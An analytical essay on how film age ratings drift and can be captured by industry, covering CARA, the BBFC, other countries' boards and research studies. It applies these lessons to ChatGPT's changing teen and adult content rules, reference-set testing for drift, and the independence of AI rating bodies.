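Some old films have received stricter ratings on re-release. In the United States, Franco Zeffirelli's *Romeo and Juliet* went from G to PG, and *Psycho* went from the equivalent of a PG to an R.

The BBFC raised *Mary Poppins* from U to PG in February 2024, before a cinema re-release for its 60th anniversary, because the film twice uses "Hottentots", an old racial insult for an indigenous people of southern Africa. Under the BBFC's guidelines, discriminatory language is unlikely to be acceptable at U unless the film clearly disapproves of it, and *Mary Poppins* does not (BBFC, *Meeting of the Statutory Classifiers*, 2024). The BBFC applies its current guidelines to any old film that a distributor resubmits, so the rating can go up or down.

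ITV News' *Why has Mary Poppins’ UK age rating been and what prompted its reclassification?* (2024) lists changes in both directions. *Jurassic Park* and *School of Rock* went from PG to 12A in 2023, and *Ratatouille* went from U to PG, while *Fight Club* dropped from 18 to 15. *Return of the Jedi* rose to PG in 2023, according to Deccan Herald's *Mary Poppins gets new age rating in Britain for racist language*. ITV News adds that the BBFC has historically lowered more ratings than it has raised. Distributors choose which films to resubmit, so neither the examples nor the overall count comes from a random sample.

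The British guidelines had a similar history. *New BBFC guidelines published* (Kermode, 2024) describes three decades of gradual relaxation before the board took a tougher line on subjects such as sexual violence and suicide. Even then, it became more lenient on cannabis and sexual jokes. An overall trend can therefore hide what a parent needs to know, such as that some junior categories have become stricter about racist insults while PG-13 has become looser about superheroes with guns.

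### Changed films, changed standards or changed raters

Ratings creep can come from changes in the films, the standard or the raters. The studies of American films cannot fully separate these causes.

Suppose a category allows violence up to 7 on a 10-point scale. Its films average 4 in one decade and 6.5 in the next, though none goes above 7. Parents would notice the difference, which arose because studios made more violent films while the limit stayed at 7.

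A board's standard changes when the board rewrites its guidelines, as the BBFC does after each consultation. CARA's standard can also change without a rewrite, because it is defined by what most parents would think. If raters would give the same film a different rating under the same standard, then the raters have changed, perhaps because they have grown used to violence or because new raters interpret the rules differently.

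Average violence scores can mislead because moving one film between categories can raise the average in both. Suppose three PG-13 films have violence scores of 3, 4 and 5, and three R films have scores of 6, 8 and 10. The averages are 4 and 8. If the board moves the film with a 6 down to PG-13, the PG-13 average rises to 4.5 and the R average rises to 9. Nalkur and colleagues found this pattern. R films became more violent, while films that would once have been rated R entered PG-13. Films also became more explicit overall, so the shift in the boundary was probably only part of the explanation.

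If a board rates the same film twice and the rating changes, the cause must be either the standard or the people applying it. When the BBFC gave *Mary Poppins* (1964) a new rating, it named the guideline responsible. To find out whether raters have changed, a board would also have to keep the written standard fixed.

### Why raters drift

People can become more tolerant of violence and sex in films within a single sitting. *Parental Desensitization to Violence and Sex in Movies* (Romer et al., 2014) describes an experiment in which 1,000 American parents watched six short scenes in random order and gave the youngest suitable age for each film. The average age fell from 16.9 at the start to 13.9 at the end for violent films, and from 17.2 to 14.0 for sexual content. The paper suggests that the same process might affect professional raters, who watch far more films than most parents do.

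Their 2018 experiment changed the explanation. Later clips upset parents more than earlier ones, the opposite of what we would expect if parents had become emotionally numb. As they watched, parents came to see the justified violence as more justified and became more willing to let their children watch it. A rater could therefore become more lenient about violence while still finding it disturbing, so asking raters whether a film upset them would not reveal the drift.

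Both experiments tested parents in a single session, so they do not show how long the effect lasts or whether it accumulates over a rater's seven-year term. CARA's turnover should limit any drift from the job itself, since each new rater arrives with an ordinary parent's viewing habits. But turnover cannot help if PG-13 films have already made ordinary parents more tolerant. The board's decisions affect what parents see, which may affect the opinions the board then follows. The association's claim that it reflects standards without setting them does not account for this loop.

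Comparing each new film with recent decisions can also make a category more permissive. Suppose a panel accepts any scene up to 3% stronger than the strongest one it has already accepted, and each new film uses the full allowance. After 20 films, the limit has risen by about 81% (1.03^20 ≈ 1.81). Each decision would have looked reasonable beside the previous one, but comparing the twentieth film with the first would make the change obvious.

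Producers supply many films that could contribute to such a process. PG-13 made up 35% of top films in 1999 and 47% in 2013, according to Movie Mom's *Does PG-13 Mean Anything Anymore?* (2014). Teenagers can see PG-13 films without a parent, and the films can still contain a good deal of adult material. SDG observed that film-makers place their one permitted swear word where it will have the most effect. Thompson and Yokota found that PG-13 and R films with a violence descriptor earned significantly more than those without one. Expensive, heavily advertised action films may explain some of that difference, but a studio would still see a reason to include as much violence as the category allows.

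Raters can also drift towards strictness. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), Levari and colleagues asked people to say whether each dot in a long series was blue or purple. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, people began calling some purple dots blue. The same thing happened when people looked for threatening faces or unethical research proposals. Warning people about the effect did not prevent it, and neither did paying them to be consistent.

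Suppose reviewers checking an AI tier for teenagers see 100 replies a day, and 20 are clearly too strong. The company improves its model, and the number falls to two. The reviewers may then start to flag mild replies that they would have passed a month earlier. If the company trains its classifier on their new labels, the tier will become stricter without anyone having decided that it should. Mixing old examples into the daily queue to keep the share of clear violations about the same should reduce this effect.

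Which influence is stronger probably depends on what the raters see. CARA's raters have seen more and more shootings in PG-13 films, so the American experiments on tolerance fit their situation better. Reviewers of an improving chatbot see fewer violations over time, which is closer to the experiment with the dots.

### ChatGPT's rules since 2025

OpenAI's written rules have moved in different directions for adults and teenagers. Nolan (2025) reports in *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* that OpenAI first relaxed the Model Spec's rules on sexual and violent content in February 2025, before the October announcement, and called the change a move away from "AI paternalism".

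| Date | Users | Change |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | All | The Model Spec permits written erotica and other sensitive material in appropriate contexts |
| October 2025 | Verified adults | Altman announces that ChatGPT will allow erotica |
| December 2025 | Under 18 | OpenAI adds the Under-18 Principles and puts users of uncertain age in the teen tier |
| March 2026 | Verified adults | After two delays, OpenAI puts erotica on hold indefinitely |
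| August 2026 | Under 18 | ChatGPT for Teens rules out romantic language and encouraging emotional dependence |
| October 2026 | Under 18 | OpenAI announces less practical information about weapons and security systems |
| October 2026 | All | OpenAI announces limits on reconstructing past mass attacks and new measures against fixation on violence |

OpenAI announced that the August launch also added safety notifications for parents about eating disorders and reminders to teenagers not to upload private or sensitive images. The weapons limits of 30 October apply to teenagers even when a question appears harmless, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). A pupil who asks how a museum's alarm works for a heist story may therefore get a vaguer answer than before. OpenAI has chosen to refuse more harmless questions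 on this subject to avoid missing harmful ones.

The rules on violence announced the same day also affect adults. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user appears fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) reports that the limits on content about past mass attacks apply at any age and that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected to start introducing the changes within weeks.

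Lawsuits and incidents are a likely reason for the tightening. By late October 2025, OpenAI faced its first wrongful-death suit, and several families had sued the company behind Character.AI over deaths, suicide attempts and other harm to their children, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. The Federal Trade Commission had also opened an inquiry into chatbots and minors. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* cited mass shootings and bombing attempts in explaining how ChatGPT handles conversations about violence.

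A looser rating gives a film studio a larger audience, and any later harm is hard to trace to one film. A chatbot company, by contrast, logs every conversation, so a family's lawyer can show a court exactly what the system wrote to a particular teenager. Wrongly refusing to help a pupil with a history essay about a massacre is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. The company therefore has good reason to keep tightening its teen tier and little reason to check whether it has become too strict.

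Companies face conflicting pressures over what to allow adults. Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Nolan that OpenAI had seen strong signs of user demand for intimate uses of its chatbot. Altman defended the planned change by saying that OpenAI was not the world's elected moral police, but doubts among the company's investors and some of its staff helped stop the product. xAI responded to similar demand by releasing a highly sexualised chatbot character, so fear of lawsuits and scandal does not make every company stricter.

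OpenAI's record covers less than two years, and a rule change soon after a lawsuit does not prove that the lawsuit caused it. Incidents have also tightened film ratings. Complaints about *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom*, a PG film in which a villain pulls out a man's beating heart, helped bring about PG-13 in 1984. The new category gave such films a stronger warning, but within 25 years PG-13 films contained as much gun violence as R-rated films. A company that tightens a rule after a scandal could likewise loosen it once the publicity fades.

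The written rules also don't reliably show what ChatGPT does. In September 2026, ChatGPT still restricted erotica for adults who asked for it, although the Model Spec had permitted some since February 2025. Finding out whether a tier has loosened or tightened therefore requires testing the system itself.

### Detecting drift with a reference set

An AI company can test every new version of its system on the same cases, whereas film boards rarely re-rate the same films. For example, the company could keep a reference set of 500 borderline items for the teen tier, some single requests and some long conversations, and run both the old and new versions on all of them.

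| | New version allows | New version refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version allowed** | 235 | 15 |
| **Old version refused** | 45 | 205 |

The old version allowed 250 of the 500 items (50%), and the new version allows 280 (56%). The new version allows 45 items that the old one refused and refuses 15 that it allowed, a net shift of 30 items, or 6 percentage points, towards permissiveness.

The company can use McNemar's test to check whether this could be chance. The test ignores the 440 items on which the versions agree. If the line had not moved, each of the other 60 would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 45 to 15, in either direction, would then occur only about once in 7,400 trials. The 95% confidence interval for the shift runs from about 3 to 9 points, so the company can be confident of the direction but much less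 sure of the size.

The calculation treats the 60 changes as independent. If 30 of the newly allowed items are versions of one question about knives, the company should count them as one change in how the system treats knives. Listing the results by subject would make such repetition obvious. The company should also run the old version twice to measure how much its answers vary. If 55 items change between those two runs, with no clear direction, then a total of 60 changes is not unusual, although a split of 45 to 15 still would be.

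The company should publish the number of items newly allowed and the number newly refused, because the net figure alone can hide large changes. A version that newly allows 45 items and newly refuses another 45 has a net shift of zero, yet it treats 90 of the 500 items differently. Parents of a child with an eating disorder would care if the tier had loosened on dieting, even if it had tightened equally on swearing.

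A shift towards permissiveness can be an improvement. The company can use the agreed ratings in the reference set to check whether the 45 newly allowed items belong above or below the line. If 40 of them are harmless questions that the old version wrongly refused, the new version has mostly improved, but if 40 are above the line, the company should not release it. A 6-point shift on borderline items does not mean that 6% of ordinary replies will change, because most ordinary requests are nowhere near the line.

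The company should compare every release with the original results as well as with the previous version. Comparing only with the previous version would repeat the panel's mistake of judging every film by the last one. Suppose each new version newly allows 10 items and newly refuses 5. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time, so no single release would give anyone reason to object. After ten such releases, however, the tier would allow 50 more of the 500 items than it did originally, a shift of 10 points. If 70 items are newly allowed and 20 newly refused compared with the original, the probability of such a split arising by chance is less than one in a million.

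A company can use the same set to tell whether its standard or its rater has changed. If it has rewritten its policy and replaced its classifier, it can run the old classifier with the new policy and the new classifier with the old policy. This is easy with a classifier that reads the policy as text, such as gpt-oss-safeguard. The company can also ask a new group of parents each year to rate some of the items without seeing the earlier ratings. If the ratings change while the items and instructions stay the same, parents' opinions have probably changed, and the company can decide openly whether to follow them.

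A fixed test set cannot show how users' requests change. Teenagers who want forbidden content will learn which wordings work and share them, much as studios learn what a PG-13 allows. A tier could then let through more of this content each month while its results on the 500 items stayed the same. The company also needs regular samples of new requests, with names and other identifying details removed.

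Even the team that trains the model should not see the reference set, or the model could learn those 500 items and drift on everything else. The company can still let others check that it has not quietly replaced awkward items by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single word. An auditor who later receives the set can check it against the published hash.

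Some items will have to change because slang dates quickly, new drugs and online challenges appear, and a company may deliberately change what it allows. After the October announcement, for example, ChatGPT should refuse to answer some harmless-looking questions about weapons that it used to answer for teenagers. Each revision needs a public record of its date, the number of items added, removed or re-rated, and the reason, so that outsiders can tell a deliberate change from an accident.

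When the company revises the set, it should run the same version of its system on both the old and new editions. Suppose the system allows 56% of the old edition and 52% of the new one. The 4-point difference comes entirely from the change in items. If the next version of the system allows 55% of the new edition, the tier has become 3 points more permissive, although comparing 55% with the old 56% would make it look slightly stricter.

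## Does it matter who pays for and controls the rater?

Film studios benefit from ratings creep, but that doesn't show they caused it. Evidence of capture has to show that ratings depend on who made a work or who controls the board, not only on the work's content.

A captured board could favour the companies that control it by giving their films milder ratings than it gives similar films from competitors. It could also rate all the industry's films more mildly than boards without industry members do. Researchers have looked for both and found much stronger evidence of the first.

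### Do studio films get milder ratings?

*The Ratings Game* (David Waguespack and Olav Sorenson, 2011) tested CARA's film ratings for favouritism. It measured content with scores from Kids-in-Mind, one of the websites Thompson and Yokota had used to study ratings creep. At the same level of content, CARA gave milder ratings to films from the Motion Picture Association's members than to films from independent distributors. Films by better-connected producers and directors also got milder ratings, while films by directors who had previously made R films got stricter ones. The study covered 2,404 films, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *PG or not PG?*.

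The size of the advantage is less clear. Sorenson said in the Robert H. Smith School of Business's *New Research Finds Bias in Hollywood's Parental Guidance Ratings for Movies* (2010) that a film with a moderate score of 12 "might be twice as likely" to get an R if an independent distributed it. That would make studio films 50% less likely to get an R, but Yale Alumni Magazine reported that those on the border between PG-13 and R were only 26% less likely. The two figures may describe films with different scores, or the 26% may mean percentage points. For instance, if 52% of independent films and 26% of studio films got an R, the studio rate would be half the independent rate and 26 percentage points lower.

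Waguespack and Sorenson offered three explanations. Raters may give in to powerful companies, they may judge a film more favorably because of its maker's reputation, or they may typecast film-makers and expect another R-rated film from a director who has made several. Only the first is capture. Typecasting would explain the stricter ratings for directors with a history of R films, and it could happen on a board that no studio controlled.

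Studios may also be better at editing films to fall just below a rating cutoff. A distributor can sometimes turn an R into a PG-13 by removing one swear word, which may leave the Kids-in-Mind score unchanged. A studio that needs teenagers in the audience will make that cut, but an independent with a film for adults may not bother. Studio films would then get milder ratings than independent films with the same score, even from impartial raters. Comparing the ratings CARA gave before any re-editing would help settle this, but CARA keeps its raters' ballots confidential.

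The magazine's example shows how hard it is to match films by content. Sorenson considered *Lost in Translation*, rated R, and *Must Love Dogs*, a PG-13 film from Warner Bros., equally risqué. But *Lost in Translation* has a scene in a strip club, and sexually oriented nudity usually rules out a PG-13. The film was also hardly an outsider to the major studios, because its American distributor, Focus Features, already belonged to Universal. The statistical result doesn't depend on this pair, and it is good evidence that a film-maker's identity affects the rating, but weaker evidence that the studios' control of the board is the reason.

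### Are boards with industry members more lenient?

Leenders and Eliashberg (2011), in *The antecedents and consequences of restrictive age-based ratings*, tested whether industry representation made boards more lenient in general. They compared how boards in nine countries rated mainstream films, mostly from Hollywood, between April 1996 and the end of 2000. They converted each rating into the minimum age for watching without a parent, and noted whether the industry had any representatives on the board or in its appeals process. After they allowed for the films' content, the boards' size and expertise, and national culture, industry representation was associated with a minimum age 0.38 years higher, which was not a significant difference.

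This was a weak test. With only nine countries, it is hard to separate the effect of industry members from other differences between boards. The measure was also yes-or-no, so CARA, where industry people decide only appeals, counted the same as a board where they help rate every film.

Still, the American board had the strictest average in the sample, at 14.1 years, so an industry-owned board can be strict overall. That average doesn't rule out favouritism, since a board could reach it while being somewhat milder with studios than with independents.

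### How could a studio influence a rating?

Fees are the most obvious way to influence a rater, but probably not the strongest. CARA charges the same fee whatever rating it gives, and a distributor who dislikes the result cannot turn to a rival American board. *"G" Is for Golden* (2018), a history published by the MPAA (now the MPA), reports that independents submitted 75% of the films rated in 2017, up from 47% in 1969. A board that wanted only to keep its customers would have good reason to please independents too.

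Control over jobs and rules gives the studios more power. Their association's head appoints CARA's chair, and ordinary raters serve at the chair's discretion. The heads of the studios' and cinema owners' associations can also rewrite the rules together, and they hear cases against distributors accused of breaking the rules. The Motion Picture Association states that its members play no part in individual ratings. Even so, the chair depends on the studios for her job, so she could lose it if she kept angering them.

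Keeping ordinary raters anonymous protects them from lobbying, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether they have ties to a studio. The association has published some details about these raters without naming them. In 2018 they included a chiropractor and a special education assistant. An AI rating body could publish similar details about its reviewers and let an outside auditor privately check their identities and financial interests.

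The industry votes directly on appeals. Under the 2020 rules, each company or organisation has one vote per appeal, however many representatives it sends.

| Group | Maximum votes in one appeal |
|---|---|
| Motion Picture Association and its member studios | 1, plus 1 for each studio |
| Cinema owners' association and cinema companies | 9 |
| Independent film companies and their trade body | 5 |
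| Organisations outside the film business | 4 |

A hearing needs at least nine members, including three from the studios' side and three from the cinemas' side. None has to come from outside the business. Members must withdraw if their own company has an interest in the film, but executives from rival studios can still take part, and they may want the same leniency when their own films come up. Observers from religious groups and other bodies can attend but cannot speak or vote.

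CARA (2024) described the Appeals Board's members as people from the industry who know film distribution and exhibition. They must judge what most American parents would think, and that knowledge is of little use for doing so.

Repeat dealings may help large studios even if no one pressures the raters. A studio that submits many films every year learns how the raters think, and senior raters will discuss scripts and cuts with anyone who asks. Joan Graves, the chair in 2018, said that film-makers and raters were "all in it together", because a misleading rating makes parents less willing to return to the cinema. Studios do share an interest in ratings that parents trust, but each also has an interest in a milder rating for its own next film.

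Large AI companies would have the same advantage over start-ups if they talked to a rating body every week. The body could reduce this advantage by publishing the general answer whenever it advised a company privately.

### The price of the top category

Distributors have often cut their films to avoid CARA's strictest category because it would cost them so much. The association never registered X as a trademark, and pornographers adopted it. By 1990, many newspapers and television stations refused advertisements for X-rated films, and many cinema chains refused to book them (Los Angeles Times, 1990). The association replaced X with NC-17 that year.

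The stigma of the X rating persisted after it was renamed NC-17. Blockbuster, the video-rental chain, refused all NC-17 films because the criteria were the same as for X, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). *Alphabet soup, or a critic's Q & A* noted that many studios asked directors to sign contracts promising a film that would qualify for an R, and that some producers had agreed with their banks not to make X-rated films. In 1992 Tri-Star insisted on editing *Basic Instinct* to reach a wider audience. Universal's chairman said NC-17 films "do not fit into our main business plan", according to TIME.

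John Fithian, president of the theatre owners' association, denied in The Advocate (2004) that there were blanket bans on NC-17 films. But the Los Angeles Times' *High hopes, low notes for film world's NC-17 rating* (2012) reported that Cinemark, the country's third-largest chain, would not show them and that the number of NC-17 releases had fallen sharply.

Richard Heffner, who ran the rating board at the time, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that major studios received NC-17s "every week" and edited the films down to an R. This counts against the simplest version of capture, since the raters regularly gave the studios ratings they did not want.

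Heffner was defending an NC-17 for *Whore*, a film from a smaller company, Trimark. He complained that Trimark had resubmitted it unchanged even though the film-makers knew the reasons for the rating. Trimark's chairman said nobody had told the company what the problems were. If the chairman was right, Trimark lacked information that a major studio would probably have had.

The MPAA's published total is 524 films rated X or NC-17 in fifty years, about ten a year and 1.8% of all ratings. If studios really received one of these ratings every week, the total omits most of those first decisions. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether studios and independents get the same treatment at the first screening, or the same help afterwards.

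An R rating also costs a film revenue, though probably less than the raw earnings gap suggests. In Waguespack and Sorenson's sample, films rated PG or PG-13 earned 76% more than R films, but many R films would have attracted smaller audiences under any rating. Leenders and Eliashberg controlled for budget, stars, genre and number of screens. They found that raising a film's minimum age from 13 to 17 was associated with an opening weekend up to 18% smaller, but that stricter ratings had no significant relationship with total earnings. They could not separate the effect of the rating from the effect of the content.

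AI companies could face a similar penalty if investors or business partners objected to adult tiers, as OpenAI's investors did to its planned erotica mode. A company might then try to fit as much adult material as possible into the tier below. A rating body for AI should publish both its first and final decisions on each product, so outsiders can see what changed.

### The association's defence

CARA points to parents' satisfaction with its ratings. It commissioned a survey of 1,502 American parents in November 2025, reported in the Motion Picture Association's *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings* (2026). In the survey, 91% said the ratings were helpful, 83% said they were accurate, and 85% said the films they had seen in the past year had the right rating. Of the 220 parents who had seen a film they considered wrongly rated, 72% said the rating was too soft and 12% said it was too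 harsh.

These are good results for a public information service, even allowing for who paid for the survey. They are weak evidence about favouritism, because a parent who is happy with the PG-13 on a studio film has no way of knowing that an independent film with similar content got an R.

One result in the same survey suggests CARA is more lenient than most parents. Only 43% thought PG-13 or a milder rating was appropriate for a film containing the "F-word", yet CARA's rules usually allow one use in a PG-13 film. The question did not mention how often or in what context a character said the word, so some parents may have imagined a film full of swearing.

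The association also stresses how rarely distributors appeal. They appealed 428 of the 29,791 ratings up to September 2018, or 1.4%, and won 165 times. In 2017 they appealed five times and won once. The low number could mean that distributors accept their ratings as fair, but it could also mean that they find it cheaper to cut the film or that small companies don't expect to win.

Appellants won 39% of appeals, even though the rules set a high bar for overturning a rating. Either the raters made serious mistakes in many of these cases, or the Appeals Board was more sympathetic to film companies than its rules suggest. Comparing success rates for members and independents, ideally for films with similar content, would help show which.

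### Boards under other control

Britain's BBFC is also funded by fees, but bodies outside the film industry can overrule it. Westminster's council, for example, banned David Cronenberg's *Crash* from its cinemas after the BBFC had passed it for adults. Distributors can also appeal decisions on discs to a separate Video Appeals Committee. In 2007 the BBFC showed that a fee-funded board can still refuse a paying customer outright when it declined to classify Rockstar's violent game *Manhunt 2*, making the game illegal to sell in Britain. The committee later overturned the refusal.

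In Australia, a separate Review Board can reconsider the statutory Classification Board's decisions if the minister or, in some cases, someone else affected by them asks, so a review can make a classification stricter or milder. But state control can also delay reform. Australia had no adult category for games until 2013, partly because every state had to agree to change the scheme and South Australia's attorney-general had refused for years.

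Germany's game rating board, the USK, divides control between the industry and the state. The games industry runs and funds it. Independent youth-protection experts recommend an age category, and a representative of the federal states who sits with them issues the legally binding rating. Both the publisher and the representative can appeal. The publisher pays for the examination but cannot decide the outcome, and the state does not need its own organisation to test every game.

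These examples show that a board can take industry money without letting the industry make the final decision on ratings. Showing that such a board's ratings are fairer would require a study like Waguespack and Sorenson's for each board. In Britain, for instance, researchers could compare the BBFC's ratings of films with the same level of content from large and small distributors.

American lawmakers are less free to share control this way. In 1970 a federal court struck down a Pennsylvania law that relied on the association's ratings to decide which trailers cinemas could show before family films. The court found the ratings too vague to serve as a legal standard. In other cases, courts objected to legislatures handing public power to a private body. A state that wanted to regulate AI tiers would therefore need to write its own standard rather than make a private board's ratings compulsory.

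### A film-style rating board for AI

ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, has proposed a voluntary rating system for AI modelled on American film ratings. Developers would submit their systems to an independent evaluator, which would test them against public criteria. Systems that passed could carry labels such as "child-safe" or "mental-health appropriate". Either an independent expert body or an industry coalition could create the ratings.

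The proposal includes several safeguards against capture:

- A council of large and small developers, state regulators, consumer advocates, academics and civil society groups would govern the system.
- Council members would serve temporary, staggered terms.
- The public could comment on its decisions, and outside auditors and researchers would help to review its methods and results.
- State attorneys general would act against false claims and monitor the rating body itself.

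CARA has few of these features, so its reputation with parents is not evidence that those features work. ProMarket attributes the film system's success to public accountability and the studios' concern for their reputations, but the studios could have cared about parents' trust and still received milder ratings than their competitors.

The proposal mainly aims to protect small companies from a patchwork of state laws. ProMarket argues that a start-up with an average monthly budget of $55,000 cannot easily build a different version of its product for each state. This concern is reasonable, but Waguespack and Sorenson found that the film rating system puts small companies at a disadvantage. An AI board that copied that system could replace one burden on start-ups with another. The board should at least test for this disadvantage every year by comparing the ratings of large and small developers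 whose systems gave similar answers in testing.

ProMarket's model for the council is the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and divides its votes equally between industry, environmental and community groups. Important decisions need support from all three, so companies cannot write the standard alone. But forestry companies choose and pay the auditors who inspect them. ProMarket does not specify who would choose and pay the evaluators of AI systems. If AI companies did, evaluators who wanted to be hired again would have a reason to be lenient, even if the standard were excellent.

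### An AI tester with AI companies' money

The parents' advice charity Common Sense Media launched its Youth AI Safety Institute on 5 May 2026. The Institute sets safety standards for the AI that children use, tests products and publishes the results. Its annual budget is $20 million, according to *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026).

The Institute's funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest, along with wealthy individuals and charitable foundations. Common Sense Media's *We're crash-testing AI* acknowledges that some funders make products the Institute tests, but says the Institute alone is responsible for its standards and evaluations and has complete editorial independence.

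According to the Common Sense Media (2026) launch announcement, current employees and affiliates of funders or partner organisations cannot sit on the Institute's board of advisers. This rule excludes current OpenAI executives but allows people who have left the industry, such as John Giannandrea, Apple's former head of AI. It also doesn't address the more basic risk that the Institute may need its funders to give again next year.

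A donation can give a company more influence than a film fee, because a donor can stop giving, while a studio must pay CARA whether or not it likes the rating. The published list of funders does not show how much each one gave. If AI companies supplied $1 million of the $20 million, the Institute could easily manage without their money, but if they supplied $12 million, losing it would mean dismissing much of the staff.

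The Institute compares its work to crash-testing cars, but neither of the two main American crash-test programmes relies on gifts from carmakers. The federal government runs one, and insurance companies fund the other. Insurers pay for injuries and damaged cars, so they benefit when the tests are strict.

Common Sense Media is also OpenAI's political partner. On 9 January 2026, the two organizations announced that they had merged two competing California ballot measures into one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026), which wrote the measure, says the act would require companies to check users' ages, restrict companion chatbots for minors, and undergo independent audits whose findings on child safety risks would go to the state's attorney general.

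Campaigning together gives OpenAI and Common Sense Media a reason to stay on good terms, even if the measure they supported was strong. Common Sense Media had also helped OpenAI decide what its published teen safety policies should cover, so it could end up testing OpenAI's products against rules it had helped to write.

Common Sense Media has nevertheless rated OpenAI's product severely. Hendrix lists its ratings as "high risk" for ChatGPT-5 and Google's Gemini for schools, "moderate risk" for Claude, and "unacceptable risk" for Grok. Bruce Reed, who leads Common Sense Media's AI work, told Hendrix that companies have no say in the tests or in what the Institute publishes, and that the companies it rates yell at it "all the time".

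A harsh rating of a donor's product is evidence of independence, because a tester fully controlled by its donors would not publish one. But the rating might still have been harsher without the money. Common Sense Media published its assessments of leading chatbots before the Institute's launch, so they are weak evidence of how the new funding will affect ratings. The Institute's test of ChatGPT for Teens is more relevant because the OpenAI Foundation was already a funder by then.

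Comparing the ratings that donors and non-donors received does not show whether funding influenced them either. Anthropic's Claude did better than Google's product for schools, and Google is not on the list of funders. But Claude may have been safer, and ChatGPT got the same "high risk" rating as Google's product despite the OpenAI Foundation's support. Four products are far too few for a test like the one Waguespack and Sorenson ran on 2,404 films.

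The Institute could allow such a test by publishing its raw scores as well as its final labels. It could also remove company names from chatbot transcripts before its reviewers grade them. Some reviewers would still recognise a chatbot's style, but removing the names would reduce the effect of reputation, which may have helped famous directors with CARA.

### Which safeguards work?

The best evidence on how to pay a rater comes from a study of pollution audits, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher.

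For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. The auditors' reports became much more accurate, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging whether a chatbot is too affectionate with a teenager. Still, an AI rating body could copy the whole arrangement. Companies would pay into a common fund, the body would assign each a tester at random, and another team would repeat a sample of the tests without knowing the first results.

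The evidence about who should sit on a board is weaker. Leenders and Eliashberg found that larger boards gave stricter ratings, by about 0.2 years for each extra member, and that boards with experts in fields such as psychology were far more lenient than other boards. But only France and Italy had such experts, so the difference may have more to do with those countries than with expertise. Their study also gives no reason to think that removing industry members would by itself make ratings stricter.

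Staggered terms, public comment, conflict-of-interest rules for advisers and promises of editorial independence are sensible, and most cost little. But none of the studies of film ratings tested them, so a company or regulator should not treat them as proof that a rater is independent. Publishing each funder's contribution and the raw test scores would be more useful, because outsiders could then check whether companies that gave more money got milder ratings for similar scores.

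## Why do countries rate the same content differently?

A board's ratings depend only partly on who controls it. Boards in different countries often rate the same Hollywood film differently, even when they have no stake in it. One board may be stricter about everything. The boards may also have different concerns, so that swearing matters more in one country and violence in the other. An AI company could match a generally stricter country by lowering one cut-off score, but to match a country with different concerns, it needs separate scores for violence, sex, swearing and so on.

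### How large are the differences?

In a nine-country study, Leenders and Eliashberg compared each country's ratings with the American ratings of the same films. They also tested the effect of having industry members on rating boards.

| Country | Films compared | Average minimum age | American average for the same films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 156 | 13.1 | 13.9 |
| UK | 135 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
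| Germany | 136 | 10.8 | 13.9 |
| Sweden | 107 | 10.6 | 14.2 |
| Hong Kong | 73 | 10.4 | 14.6 |
| Spain | 122 | 7.7 | 13.9 |
| Italy | 26 | 2.7 | 14.5 |
| France | 93 | 1.6 | 14.0 |

The differences were similar when the researchers compared only versions with the same running time. This suggests that they weren't mainly due to distributors sometimes cutting films for foreign markets, which could lead to milder ratings there.

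The French and Italian averages may be unreliable because they seem inconsistent with the study's other figures. The study reports that 66% of films in France were open to all ages. The next French category starts at 12, so if the remaining films were rated at least 12, the average would be above 4. In Italy, only 19% were reportedly open to all ages and the next category starts at 14, so the same calculation gives an average above 11. France looks lenient whether we use the reported average or the recalculated one, but Italy could belong with Germany and Sweden.

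Converting ratings to minimum ages also treats different kinds of rating as equal. Australia's M rating is advisory, so cinemas don't have to enforce it, but it counts as 15, the same as the legally restricted MA15+.

### Two films, three boards

Leenders and Eliashberg compare how three boards rated two films from the late 1990s, the monster film *Godzilla* and the romantic comedy *My Best Friend's Wedding*.

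| Film | United States | Australia | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Godzilla* | PG-13 | PG (counted as 10) | 11 |
| *My Best Friend's Wedding* | PG-13 | M (counted as 15) | All ages |

The American board put the comedy and the monster film in the same category. The Australian board thought the comedy needed the stronger warning, and the Swedish board thought the monster film did. Making either of these two boards stricter or more lenient overall could not reconcile their decisions, because they disagree about which film is stronger.

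The probable explanation is that the comedy's strongest material is sexual humour and swearing, while *Godzilla* shows a monster destroying New York. In 2014 Price, Palsson and Gentile used content scores from Screen It! and Kids-in-Mind for more than 1,000 films to estimate how much weight countries gave to sex, violence and profanity when they gave films a mature rating. Scandinavian countries put the least weight on sex and the most on violence, which fits both Swedish decisions. The United States and the Asian countries put the most weight on sex. Among English-speaking countries, the United States also put the most weight on profanity and the least on violence. Australia should therefore have been stricter than the United States with *Godzilla* and more lenient with the comedy, but neither Australian decision fits, so the general pattern does not predict every rating.

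Price and colleagues call the American approach puzzling because the evidence of harm to children is strongest for violence. The approach makes more sense given that CARA follows parents' views, and parents complain to it more about language and sex than about violence. A board that aimed to prevent harm would probably weigh violence more heavily.

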